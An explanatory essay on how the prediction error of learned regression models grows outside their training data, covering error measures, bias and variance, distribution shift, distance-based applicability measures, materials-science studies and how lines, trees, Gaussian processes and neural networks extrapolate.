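# How the prediction error of learned models grows away from their training data, and how it accumulates when predictions are combined

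## Regression models, training distributions and prediction error

A regression model is a formula or computer program that predicts a number, such as the price of a house, from other facts about the case. Its makers fit it to past examples, and it usually predicts well on new cases that resemble them. On cases that don't, its error can be many times larger, often with no sign of this in the output. Errors also combine when someone adds up hundreds of predictions to estimate a total for a whole system, or uses one prediction as the input to the next. Chemists, geneticists, weather forecasters and engineers who model computer performance all face these problems, and much of the mathematics is the same.

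### Fitting a model and testing it

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) introduces regression with house prices. Suppose someone has a list of past sales in one city, with the floor area, age and price of each house. The list is the training data. Area and age are the inputs (statisticians also call them covariates), and price is the output. The simplest model is a weighted sum:

$$\text{price} = w_1 \cdot \text{area} + w_2 \cdot \text{age} + c$$

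Fitting the model means choosing the two weights and the constant. The usual method, least squares, chooses the values that minimize the average squared difference between the actual and predicted prices in the list. For a weighted sum, an exact formula gives these values, provided that no input is itself a weighted sum of the others. Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers and no such formula. A computer starts with random values and changes them in small steps, each of which tends to lower the average squared error. Because the starting values are random, two runs on the same data can produce different models.

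The fitted model might predict a house's price, in thousands of dollars, as 50 plus 2 for every square metre minus 1 for every year of age. It then predicts a price of $240,000 for a ten-year-old house of 100 square metres.

Such a model's error on the training sales is a poor guide to how well it predicts other sales, because fitting sets the weights to make the training error small. A lookup table of past sales would have zero error on its own entries but would be useless for any other house. Flexible curves can come close to this. A polynomial of degree nine or less can pass through any ten points with different inputs, even if the points follow no pattern. Modellers therefore set some of the sales aside at random before fitting and measure the model's error on those.

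The justification for this practice is an assumption, that training cases and future cases are independent draws from one and the same probability distribution, the training distribution. If that holds, the held-out error is on average equal to the error that the model would make over an endless stream of new cases. The uncertainty of the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of held-out cases, so four times as many cases halve it. (The guarantee weakens if the modeller tries many models on the same held-out set and keeps the winner, whose score will then be somewhat flattering.)

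This argument does not cover cases from another distribution. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used university students as healthy controls. A model could separate the two groups almost perfectly, even on held-out samples from the same collection, but the groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else unrelated to the disease. Real patients would not differ from healthy men of their own age in those ways. Even within the training distribution, held-out error is an average, so errors on rare kinds of input have little effect on it.

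### Measures of error

The residual of a prediction is the true value minus the predicted value, so a positive residual means the prediction was too low. The table shows the results of applying the price formula above to four held-out houses, and to four identical houses in a hypothetical second city where every house sells for $100,000 more. Prices in the table are in thousands of dollars.

| House | Predicted | Price in first city | Residual | Price in second city | Residual |
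|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m², 20 years old | 210 | 200 | −10 | 300 | +90 |
| 100 m², 10 years old | 240 | 250 | +10 | 350 | +110 |
| 140 m², 20 years old | 310 | 300 | −10 | 400 | +90 |
| 150 m², 30 years old | 320 | 350 | +30 | 450 | +130 |

Three summary measures recur throughout the literature. With $r_i$ for the residual of case $i$, $y_i$ for its true value, $\bar y$ for the average true value and $n$ for the number of cases, they are

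$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |r_i|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^2}, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i r_i^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}.$$

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the residuals, ignoring sign. It is 15 in the first city and 105 in the second. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is in the same units but gives large residuals more weight. It is 17.3 in the first city and 106.3 in the second. RMSE is never below MAE, and a wide gap between the two indicates that a few predictions are much worse than the rest.

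R-squared compares the model's predictions with a baseline that always predicts the average of the true values. Perfect predictions score 1 and the baseline scores 0. The model scores 0.90 in the first city and −2.6 in the second.

R-squared can be negative on new data, although many introductory texts give its range as 0 to 1. That range is correct for a least-squares fit with a constant term, judged on its own training data, because the fit could have been a flat line at the average and so cannot do worse than one. The documentation of *r2_score*, a function in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, notes that the score can be negative because a model can be arbitrarily bad. The statistician Raschka (2021), in *Regarding negative value of sklearn.metrics.r2_score and sklearn.metrics.explained_variance_score*, adds that this usually happens when someone heavily overfits the training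 set and then applies the model to a test set. In the second city, the score is negative for a different reason. The model still puts the four houses in the right order, but its predictions are so far off in level that guessing the city's average price for every house would give smaller errors.

R-squared also depends on how much the true values in the test set vary. In the first city, the squared residuals average 300, and the prices have a variance of 3,125. If the prices had a variance of only 300, the same residuals would give an R-squared of zero. R-squared can therefore drop from one test set to another because the errors are larger or only because the true values vary less, so it helps to check the MAE or RMSE as well.

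### Noise, bias and variance

Errors of the same size can have quite different causes. Write the true output at an input $x$ as $y = g(x) + \varepsilon$, where $g(x)$ is the average output for cases with that input and $\varepsilon$ is noise with average zero: two houses of equal area and age rarely sell for the same price. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the prediction of a model fitted to one random training set, and $\bar f(x)$ the average of such predictions over all the training sets of that size that chance might have delivered. The error is then a sum of three pieces,

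$$y - \hat f(x) = \varepsilon + \big(g(x) - \bar f(x)\big) + \big(\bar f(x) - \hat f(x)\big),$$

and squaring and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \hat f(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\big(g(x) - \bar f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x) - \bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

The cross terms drop out because the first and last pieces average to zero and are independent of each other. *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) made this decomposition standard in machine learning. Suppose ten-year-old houses of 120 square metres sell for 280 on average, with a standard deviation of 15. Suppose also that models fitted to different samples of sales predict 272 on average for such a house, with a standard deviation of 6. The expected squared error is 15²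 + 8² + 6² = 325, and its square root is about 18. Noise accounts for 225 of the 325, and no model that uses only area and age can remove it.

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same when a model is refitted to new data of the same kind, and variance is the part that changes from fit to fit. Bias can come from a model form that is too rigid, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relation. Geman and colleagues argued that low bias requires accepting high variance. Neal (2019) points out in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* that the formula does not require this trade-off, and both terms can fall together as a neural network gets wider.

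The same split applies across cases as well as across fits. In the second city the four residuals average +105, so the bias over those houses is +105. Their deviations from that average are −15, +5, −15 and +25, with a mean square of 275, and the mean squared error there is 105² + 275 = 11,300. The deviations average to zero but the bias does not, which matters when predictions are added together.

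### Inputs from elsewhere

The support of a distribution is the region where its data can fall. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) defines it exactly as the set of points for which every neighbourhood, however small, has a probability above zero. If houses in the first city range from 50 to 250 square metres with no gaps, the support for floor area is that interval. A list of sales is finite and may contain few houses from some parts of the support. Extrapolation is prediction for inputs outside the region that the training data cover.

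A house-price model can go wrong in another city for two reasons. One is covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and output stays the same. For example, the second city's houses might be bigger and older, but any given house would sell for the same price in either city. The other is concept shift, where the relation itself changes, so a house of the same area and age sells for a different price, as in the table. A new city will probably differ in both ways.

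Reweighting the training data can often correct covariate shift inside the support. If houses above 150 square metres make up 10% of sales in the first city and 40% in the second, the modeller can give each such sale a weight of 4 and every other sale a weight of two-thirds, to match the proportions in the second city. Each weight is the probability of the input in the new distribution divided by its probability in the old one. This fails for a house of 400 square metres, which is outside the support, because the divisor is zero and the training data contain no such sales to reweight. *Dive into Deep Learning* therefore requires every test input to have a nonzero probability in the training distribution.

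Outside the support, the two kinds of shift become hard to distinguish. To say that the relation has changed, one has to compare the old and new relations at the same input. Chen and Xia prove that the training distribution does not determine the old relation where it places no data. Any values there are equally compatible with it, so the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value and cannot be estimated from samples. Their own replacement mostly compares each new input with nearby training inputs. A chemist may have good reason to believe that one law governs all molecules, including those far from the training set, but that belief has to come from outside the data. Any proof about extrapolation rests on some assumption of this kind. In *Into the Danger Zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) consider a least-squares fit to noisy training data from inside a box, with test inputs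 from anywhere in a larger box around the first. They ask what the unknown function must be like for the fit to remain accurate in the larger box.

An input is either inside the support or outside it. A house of 260 square metres and a castle are both outside, but most people would trust the formula more for the house. Practitioners therefore also want to measure how far an input is from the training data.

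### Ensembles and composed predictions

An ensemble is a set of models fitted to the same task, such as the same network trained from different random starting values or on different random subsets of the sales. Users average the members' outputs to get a prediction and treat the disagreement among the members as an estimate of uncertainty. If five models price a house at 268, 270, 272, 274 and 276 thousand dollars, the prediction is 272 thousand and the estimated uncertainty is a few thousand. The spread approximates the variance term in the decomposition. It does not reflect any bias that all five models share, so they would still agree closely if such houses really sold for 400 thousand.

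A composed prediction is one built from several others. One way to build it is by addition: a bank that wants the value of a whole street predicts the price of each house and sums, and an engineer can estimate the run time of a program by summing the predicted times of its operations. The error of the total is then the sum of the residuals, signs included, and how large that sum gets depends on whether they tend to cancel. The other way is to feed a prediction back in as an input. A model that forecasts next month's average price from this month's can run for a year ahead if its user enters each forecast as the starting point for the next:

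$$\text{adding: } \hat Y = \hat f(x_1) + \dots + \hat f(x_n), \qquad \text{feeding in: } \hat x_{t+1} = \hat f(\hat x_t).$$

In the chain, an error in March changes the input for April, whereas in the sum, a bad prediction for one house doesn't change the input for the next. A series of errors in the chain can move the inputs to a region where the model had no training data, even though the first input was ordinary.

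How fast does a learned model's prediction error grow as inputs move away from the training data, and does distance predict that growth well? Why do people who build and use these models so often fail to notice it? What happens to the errors when many predictions are summed or chained?

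## What it means for an input to be far from the training data

To measure how far a new house is from the first city's sales, a modeller has to decide which facts about a house count, how to weigh a difference in floor area against a difference in age, and how to combine the house's distances from hundreds of past sales into one number. None of these decisions has a standard answer, and two reasonable choices can lead to opposite rankings of the same houses.

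### Measures computed from the inputs

The simplest measure is the distance to the nearest neighbour, the most similar case in the training data, or the average distance to the nearest few. This is usually the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each input variable. Modellers normally rescale every variable to a standard deviation of one first, because otherwise the result would depend on units, such as whether floor area is recorded in square metres or square feet. An input next to one stray training case can get almost the same score as an input surrounded by many, a weakness that Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*.

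The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the average of the training data, and it allows for correlations between the inputs. With $\mu$ for the average training input and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix, which holds the variances of the inputs and how they vary together, it is

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

Suppose that houses have an average area of 120 square metres, with a standard deviation of 40, and an average of five rooms, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Suppose also that the correlation between area and number of rooms is 0.9. A house of 200 square metres with eight rooms is two standard deviations above average on both. A house of the same size with two rooms is two standard deviations above average on area and two below on rooms. The straight-line distance from the average is 2.8 standard deviations in both cases, but the Mahalanobis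 distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because houses that large rarely have only two rooms.

For a least-squares fit with a constant term, this distance has an exact link to error. If the noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ everywhere, then the variance of the prediction at $x$, over repeated samples of prices for the same $n$ training houses, is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{D(x)^2}{n-1}\right).$$

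Variance therefore grows with the square of the Mahalanobis distance, but bias does not follow this rule. Statisticians call the quantity in brackets the leverage. Chemists who predict the properties of compounds from their structure often distrust a prediction whose leverage is more than three times the average, according to *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012).

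The convex hull of the training data is the set of all weighted averages of training points, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. In two dimensions it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Many authors call a prediction inside the hull interpolation and one outside it extrapolation.

Kernel density estimation puts a small bump of fixed width on every training point and adds the bumps up. The total, $\hat p(x)$, is high where training points are crowded and low where they are sparse. Schultz and colleagues turn it into a dissimilarity score between 0 and 1,

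$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{\hat p(x)}{\max_i \hat p(x_i)},$$

where the maximum is over the training points. A score of 0 means that the input is in the most crowded part of the data. Their bumps fall to exactly zero at a certain distance, so an input with no training point within that distance scores 1.

### A ring of training points

Schultz and colleagues use points on a circle to show how the hull can fail, and the same example is a hard test for the other measures. Suppose 100 sensors are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one kilometre around a factory chimney. An engineer fits a model of air pollution to their readings, with the two map coordinates as inputs. The table compares three places where the engineer might want a prediction. The density measure uses bumps that reach 200 metres.

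| Place | Distance to nearest sensor | Mahalanobis distance | Inside the hull? | Density score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the chimney | 1 km | 0 | yes | 1 |
| 50 metres outside the ring, next to a sensor | 0.05 km | 1.5 | no | 0.14 |
| 3 km from the chimney, in line with a sensor | 2 km | 4.2 | no | 1 |

The air at the chimney probably differs most from the sensor readings, but the chimney's Mahalanobis distance is zero because it is at the exact average of the sensor positions. The chimney is also inside the hull, while a place 50 metres from a sensor is outside. The nearest-neighbour distance and the density score both put the chimney far from the data. However, the density score is the same for the chimney and for the place three kilometres away, because it stops rising beyond the last bump.

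Despite this ceiling, the density score was informative when Schultz and colleagues tested it on four sets of materials data and one synthetic set, with four types of model. Groups of cases with higher scores generally had larger errors, so the score can also serve as a warning. Errors on single cases were harder to predict, because a model that has learned nothing relevant to a case will sometimes be right by luck. They also caution that the density may carry too little information when there are very many inputs.

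### High-dimensional inputs and learned representations

A photograph has thousands of inputs, one or more for each pixel, and the convex hull is nearly useless in that many dimensions. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 about points spread evenly through a ball in $k$ dimensions. As $k$ grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of $N$ earlier ones tends to zero if $N$ is below $2^{k/2}/k$ and to one if $N$ is above it. For 100 dimensions that threshold is about 11 trillion points. The threshold is so high because a point is outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in any one direction, and high-dimensional spaces have a great many directions.

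Balestriero and colleagues found much the same pattern in three standard collections of real images. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images dropped exponentially with the number of pixels considered, and was negligible long before they reached full images. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that every test image in one of these collections, the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, lies outside the hull, though not far outside. Neural networks classify most such images correctly, so being outside the hull doesn't by itself make a prediction unreliable.

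Straight-line distance, too, works poorly when there are many inputs. If two points each have 200 independent, normally distributed inputs, the squared distance between them has a standard deviation of only 10% of its average, so the nearest training point is hardly nearer than a typical one.

One response is to measure distance between learned representations instead of raw inputs. A neural network computes its output in stages, and its learned representation of an input is the list of numbers at a late stage, often the last before the output. Two photographs of the same cat may differ in nearly every pixel and still have similar representations. Balestriero and colleagues tried this with a network trained to classify ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. The network's representation has 512 numbers. When they kept ten of these, chosen at random, 90% of the ImageNet test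 images were inside the hull of the training images' representations. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that such numbers are largely redundant. He trained a second network to compress a 128-number representation and found that eight numbers, or even four, were enough to keep the classification accuracy. In this compressed space, nearly all test images were inside the hull. So whether the same classifier is extrapolating or interpolating on the same images depends on the coordinates used.

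When each image was represented by 16 numbers, about half of the test images were inside the hull, and Bonnasse-Gahot found that nearest-neighbour distance predicted mistakes much better than the hull did. An image inside the hull but far from every training image was more likely to be misclassified, while one just outside the hull but close to a training image was usually classified correctly. The pattern was less consistent for his weakest networks. This is good evidence against using the hull to judge whether an input is far from the training data, at least for small image classifiers.

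Distance in a learned representation can still miss inputs that are plainly new. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs, whose representations overlapped heavily with those of the cats. Given one picture of a dog and one from the training classes, the Mahalanobis distance in this representation would pick out the dog only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The training task did not require features that separate dogs from cats, so the network had not learned any.

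Having too many features can also hurt detection. In the same study, discarding the features irrelevant to the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images raised the detection score of larger networks by over ten percentage points on average. But which features were irrelevant depended on the kind of unfamiliar image, which a modeller does not know in advance. Castles pose a similar problem for a network that predicts house prices. If no house in its training data has a moat, nothing in training would lead the network to represent moats.

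### Leaving out groups of materials

The largest test of whether inputs that seem new to people are far from the training data in a way that affects error comes from materials science. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (*Communications Materials*, 2025), Li, Rubungo and colleagues removed one group of materials at a time from the training data, fitted models to the rest and tested them on the missing group. The detailed figures here are from the paper's 2024 preprint.

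The main quantity in the study is the formation energy, the energy per atom that a compound gains or loses when it forms from its elements. The values come from quantum-mechanical calculations in three public databases: JARVIS (76,000 entries), the Materials Project (146,000) and the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD, about a million). Each group contained all materials with a given chemical element, with any element from a given row or column of the periodic table, or with a given type of crystal symmetry. The groups with at least 200 materials, counted across all three databases, gave over 700 tasks. The models included two collections of decision trees (random forest and XGBoost), a graph neural network (ALIGNN) that works on the atoms and the bonds between them, and a language model that reads text descriptions of crystals.

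Most of the tasks were easy. On random held-out materials from the Materials Project, ALIGNN had an R-squared of 0.996. When the researchers left one element at a time out of the training data, it still scored above 0.95 for 85% of the elements, and the simpler XGBoost did so for 68%. ALIGNN did even better when they left out a symmetry type, scoring above 0.95 on all of the finest symmetry classes. Li and colleagues explain that a slight distortion of a cubic crystal moves it into another symmetry class, so the training data still contain near-copies of the missing crystals.

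How well a model predicts materials containing an element missing from its training data depends on how it describes atoms. One common description is a list of zeros with a 1 in the element's position. Any two elements are then $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so magnesium is no closer to calcium than to fluorine, and the model learns nothing about an element missing from its training data. ALIGNN and the tree models instead describe atoms by attributes such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, which places magnesium near chemically similar elements. The language model, which treats each element as a separate piece of text, did worst on most of the left-out elements, although it did well on random held-out materials. *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction* (Fu, Omee and Hu, 2024) also reports that physical descriptions of the elements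 gave better predictions than zeros and ones on unfamiliar materials, especially with small training sets. *Beyond training data* (2025) reports a similar benefit for compounds with elements absent from the training data.

The failures were mostly on nonmetals, especially hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. For hydrogen and fluorine compounds, ALIGNN's R-squared on the Materials Project was below zero. Every type of model in the study overestimated the formation energies of these compounds, so comparing the models with each other would not have revealed the bias. ALIGNN predicted the order of the compounds better than their actual energies. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values for hydrogen compounds and 0.9 for oxygen compounds. An analysis of which features would correct the errors suggested that chemical composition mattered more than crystal structure. No single attribute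 of the elements explained all the failures, since chlorine and sulfur are also electronegative but caused few problems.

Li and colleagues explain the difference between easy and hard tasks by distinguishing two meanings of out-of-distribution (OOD). A test set is statistically OOD if some attribute is distributed differently than in the training set, which is true of all the leave-one-out tasks by construction. It is representationally OOD if its members fall outside the region that the training data occupy in the model's representation. The researchers used UMAP to reduce the representations to a two-dimensional map, estimated the density of the training data on it, and counted a test material as inside the region if the density at its location exceeded a threshold.

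| Left-out group | Database | Share inside the training region | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | JARVIS | 76% | much lower R-squared for the 24% outside |
| Oxygen | JARVIS | 13% | R-squared above 0.9 inside, near 0 outside |
| Hydrogen | OQMD | 13% | R-squared of 0.8 inside |
| Five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% | good overall |

The last row bears on a well-known claim in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023), which described success on materials with more than four elements as an out-of-distribution ability that emerges in large models. Li and colleagues reply that nearly all such materials lie inside the region that simpler compounds already cover, and that the error fell steadily with more data. The table supports their reading, though the map itself is a weak point.

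Projecting high-dimensional data into two dimensions can place distant points next to each other. Balestriero and colleagues tested eight such methods, not including UMAP, on the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Each corner lies outside the convex hull of the others, but none of the eight maps preserved this information. The density threshold is also a choice. Still, accuracy differed sharply between the two sides of the threshold, which would be unlikely if the map were meaningless. Average error tended to fall as density rose, although density did not track error case by case.

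The study found that more training data can increase the error on materials unlike those in the training set. More data steadily reduced the error for materials with five or more elements. For hydrogen compounds in OQMD, however, the mean absolute error rose about fivefold as the training set grew from ten thousand to a million materials, none of which contained hydrogen. The errors were centred near zero with the small training set, but shifted towards overestimation and spread out with the large one. Over the same range, error on random held-out materials kept falling. Accuracy declined similarly for fluorine compounds in the Materials Project as the training set grew from a hundred to a hundred thousand materials. Li and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the chemistry of the training data, but leave the root cause open.

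People can also underestimate how new an input is. Li, DeCost and colleagues (2022) trained models on the 2018 version of the Materials Project database and tested them on compounds added in a later version. Accuracy could degrade severely, even though the new compounds came from the same database.

### Far from the data but determined by it

A measure of distance from the training data can fail to predict error when the underlying law repeats itself, even though the materials results suggest that a good measure should predict it fairly well. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, September 2026) shows this with the function $\sin(x^2+y^2)$, whose value depends only on the distance $r$ from the origin. The experiment used 1,200 training points from a quarter ring with $r$ between 1 and 2.2, and tested predictions at $r$ between 2.2 and 4.

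The training data cover values of $u = r^2$ from 1 to 4.84, and the sine repeats whenever $u$ increases by $2\pi$, or about 6.28. A query at $r = 3$ has $u = 9$. Subtracting 6.28 gives 2.72, which is the value of $u$ at $r = 1.65$, in the middle of the training ring, so anyone who knows the period can find the answer in the training data. A query at $r = 2.5$ is much closer to the ring, but shifting its $u$ of 6.25 by whole periods never gives a value in the training range. The queries that can be answered this way fall in two bands, with $r$ from about 2.70 to 3.34 and from about 3.68 to 4, and make up 56.3% of the total.

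Rocha and colleagues tested two common warning signals on these queries, the distance to the nearest training point and the disagreement within an ensemble of six neural networks. Both were higher on average for settled queries, whose answers the training data determine, than for unsettled ones. In random pairs of one settled and one unsettled query, the settled query had the larger distance 69% of the time and the larger disagreement 67% of the time. The ensemble was overconfident, since its disagreement was only about a quarter of its actual error. A program that searched through formulas recovered the exact law from the training points and answered the settled queries with an error of about $10^{-16}$.

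The paper concludes that distance ranks the queries backwards. This is true for judging whether the data determine the answer, but not for predicting whether these networks will be wrong. The networks' error was 4.43 on the queries whose answers the data determine and 4.21 on the others, for a function whose values stay between −1 and 1. A user would therefore have been right to distrust the networks on all distant queries. The data also determine those answers only if we assume that the law is periodic. The search could find the law because its list of operations included the sine, and when the researchers removed the sine, the program returned a wrong formula. This agrees with Chen and Xia's proof that data alone do not determine the relation outside the support.

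### When distance predicts error

A short calculation shows what a distance has to capture. Suppose that the true relation $g$ changes by at most $L_g$ for each unit of distance, and the model $\hat f$ by at most $L_f$. If $x'$ is the training input nearest to $x$, then

$$|g(x) - \hat f(x)| \;\le\; |g(x') - \hat f(x')| + (L_g + L_f)\cdot \text{distance}(x, x').$$

If a model is accurate on a training case, its error on nearby inputs must also be small, provided that neither the model's predictions nor the true relation changes too fast from one input to the next. Distance from the training data is weaker evidence of a large error than closeness is of a small one, because the upper bound on the error is loose for distant inputs and the actual error may be anywhere below it.

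The bound is tightest when a unit of distance corresponds to about the same change in output in every direction. In the price formula, a square metre adds two thousand dollars and a year of age subtracts one thousand, so a distance meant to predict price errors should weigh a square metre twice as heavily as a year and ignore the house number. For the repeating function, the distance between radii of 1.65 and 3 should be zero, at least if the model can use the repetition.

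The right measure of distance depends on the quantity being predicted. *Probing Feature Representations in ML Models for Materials Discovery Through Loss*, a conference abstract, describes graph neural networks trained on data without iron compounds. For iron compounds, the networks typically predicted enthalpy, a measure of energy content, well, but they predicted the band gap, which governs how a material conducts electricity, poorly. A distance computed from the inputs alone would be the same for both quantities.

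$L_g$ has to hold all the way from the training data to the new input, but it can be estimated only in regions the training data cover. A chemist with no measurements on hydrogen compounds can calculate the difference in electronegativity between hydrogen and lithium, but not how much formation energy changes across that difference.

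## How different kinds of model err beyond their data

Reasonably flexible models make similar predictions within the range of their training data, because the observations keep them all close to the same curve. Even models that agree on every training case can give very different predictions outside that range, where each model's predictions depend on how that kind of model is built.

### A straight line through a slight curve

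For a straight line with one input, the variance formula for least squares has a short derivation. Measure the input from its average, so that the training inputs $x_i$ add up to zero. Least squares then gives the line $a + bx$, where $a$ is the average output and $b = \sum x_i y_i / \sum x_i^2$. If every output has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, then $a$ has variance $\sigma^2/n$ and $b$ has variance $\sigma^2/\sum x_i^2$. The errors in $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated because the inputs add up to zero, so the variance of the fitted value at $x$ is

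$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{x^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}\right).$$

An error in $a$ moves the whole line up or down. An error in $b$ tilts it, which causes a larger prediction error the further $x$ is from the centre.

Suppose 100 training points are evenly spaced from −0.99 to 0.99, so that their squares sum to 33.3. The standard error of the line is then 0.1σ at $x = 0$, 0.2σ at 1, 0.53σ at 3 and 1.7σ at 10. Even at $x = 10$, about ten times as far from the centre as the outermost points, the line's standard error is less than twice the standard deviation of the noise in a single observation.

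All this assumes that the true relation is a straight line. Suppose it is instead $x + 0.1x^2$, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The fitted line then has, on average, a slope of 1 and a constant of 0.033, because a line can match only the average of the squared term. The true relation differs from this average line by $0.1x^2 - 0.033$.

| $x$ | Standard error of the line | Error from the missing curve |
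|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | −0.03 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.053 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 9.97 |

Over the training range, the missing curved term adds a typical error of 0.03. If we ignore the fitted line's small variance, this raises the held-out RMSE only from 0.100 to 0.104. With 100 held-out cases, chance alone moves an RMSE by about 7%, so this 4% rise would be hard to detect. At $x = 10$, the same missing term causes an error over 300 times its typical size inside the data.

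Bias outgrows variance here because the bias increases in proportion to $x^2$ and the standard error only in proportion to $x$. More data widens the gap because it shrinks only the standard error. *Using the Simple Linear Model* gives the formula for the usual 95% confidence interval, which accounts for the standard error but not the bias. At $x = 10$ the interval runs from about 9.7 to 10.4, but the true average is 20. The same limitation applies to formulas with several inputs. A note from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL) calculates the uncertainty of a fitted formula at new inputs, such as those of the ITER fusion reactor. The calculation includes errors in the coefficients but not the error caused by a term missing from the formula.

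A modeller who suspected a curve could detect it by adding an $x^2$ term to the fit. The term's coefficient would be 0.1 with a standard error of 0.034, which is usually enough to distinguish it from zero. The new model has no bias, but uncertainty in the coefficient gives its predictions a standard error of 0.3 at $x = 3$ and 3.3 at $x = 10$. It still predicts much better than the line, though not precisely.

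### Decision trees stay level

A decision tree sorts cases into groups by a series of thresholds, such as whether a house is larger than 120 square metres, and predicts the average training output of each group. Beyond the outermost threshold, every input lands in the same group, so the prediction stops changing. A tree trained on the curve above would predict about 1.1 at both $x = 1$ and $x = 10$.

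A random forest averages many trees, so its predictions cannot leave the range of the training outputs. *ForeCal* (2024) uses random forests to adjust the probabilities that classifiers produce because this limit keeps the results between 0 and 1. Boosted tree models, such as XGBoost, add up many trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Their sum can leave the range of the training outputs, but it too is constant beyond the last threshold.

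A model whose predictions stay constant beyond its training data does badly when the target keeps changing. *Progression* (2024) tested four methods on simulated data whose inputs went well beyond the training range, and the ordinary random forest did worst under every shift. A local linear forest, whose predictions continue in a straight line, did much better. In *Extrapolative ML Models for Copolymers* (2024), a random forest remained poor outside its training range even after the researchers widened that range. A deep neural network reached an R-squared of 0.98 with training data covering a fifth of the full range.

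*Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) reports that XGBoost, tested on field data, was the strongest model for some quantities but had R-squared values of −12 and −113 on two others. The test period included the network's most stressful day, when one input reached 15.3, compared with a maximum of 7.5 in the training data. The paper attributes the poor scores to the trees' inability to extrapolate and recommends neural networks where extreme events are likely. Since R-squared also depends on the spread of the true values, the scores alone don't show how large the errors were.

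### Gaussian processes return to their prior mean

A Gaussian process bases its predictions on similarity to the training cases. Its user chooses a prior mean $m$, which is the prediction in the absence of data, and a kernel $k(x, x')$, which sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs are related. The prediction is

$$\hat f(x) = m + \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i),$$

where the training data determine the weights $\alpha_i$. The most common kernel is $\exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$, with $d$ for the distance between the two inputs and $\ell$ for a length-scale. It falls from 1 at zero distance to 0.14 at two length-scales and 0.01 at three. Far from all the training points every term in the sum vanishes, and only $m$ is left. *Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2025) gives a short proof for any kernel that decays to zero. The model's estimate of its own uncertainty rises on the way out, then levels off at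 its prior value.

A Gaussian process can be pulled towards its prior mean even in a gap inside the data. *Gaussian Process with dissolution spline kernel* (2024) models how much of a drug has dissolved over time, an amount that can only increase. When the researchers removed the observations at two time points, the fitted curve no longer rose steadily, because the prior mean of zero pulled it down between the remaining points.

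The reversion comes from the kernel, and a different kernel can continue a trend. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) estimates the prior mean and kernel from earlier examples of the same kind of process. On atmospheric climate data, the method learned the seasonal cycle and an upward trend, and its RMSE was 21% lower than that of an expert-designed kernel. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) puts a Gaussian process in each leaf of a decision tree, so that predictions outside the data are no longer flat and their stated uncertainty grows.

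TabPFN, a newer kind of model, is a neural network but behaves more like a tree beyond its data. It is pretrained on millions of synthetic tables and takes a user's whole training table as input. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, compared it with Gaussian processes on simple functions, with training inputs between −1 and 1. Outside that interval, the Gaussian process soon returned to its prior mean of zero, while TabPFN stayed near the last output it had seen. *From Tables to Time* (2025) attributes TabPFN's behavior to its synthetic training tasks, which split each table at random into known and unknown rows, so the right answers usually lay within the range of the known outputs.

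*TabularMath* (2026) tested a later version, TabPFN v2.5, on tables generated from 114 mathematical problems, where nearly every test answer was beyond the training range. TabPFN v2.5 was the only method for tabular data whose median R-squared stayed positive, but it got 7.8% of the answers exactly right.

### ReLU networks become straight lines

A neural network consists of units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a simple function. One such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the output of a ReLU unit is flat on one side of a kink and a sloping line on the other. A ReLU network has finitely many units and therefore finitely many kinks, so its output in any direction is a straight line beyond the last kink.

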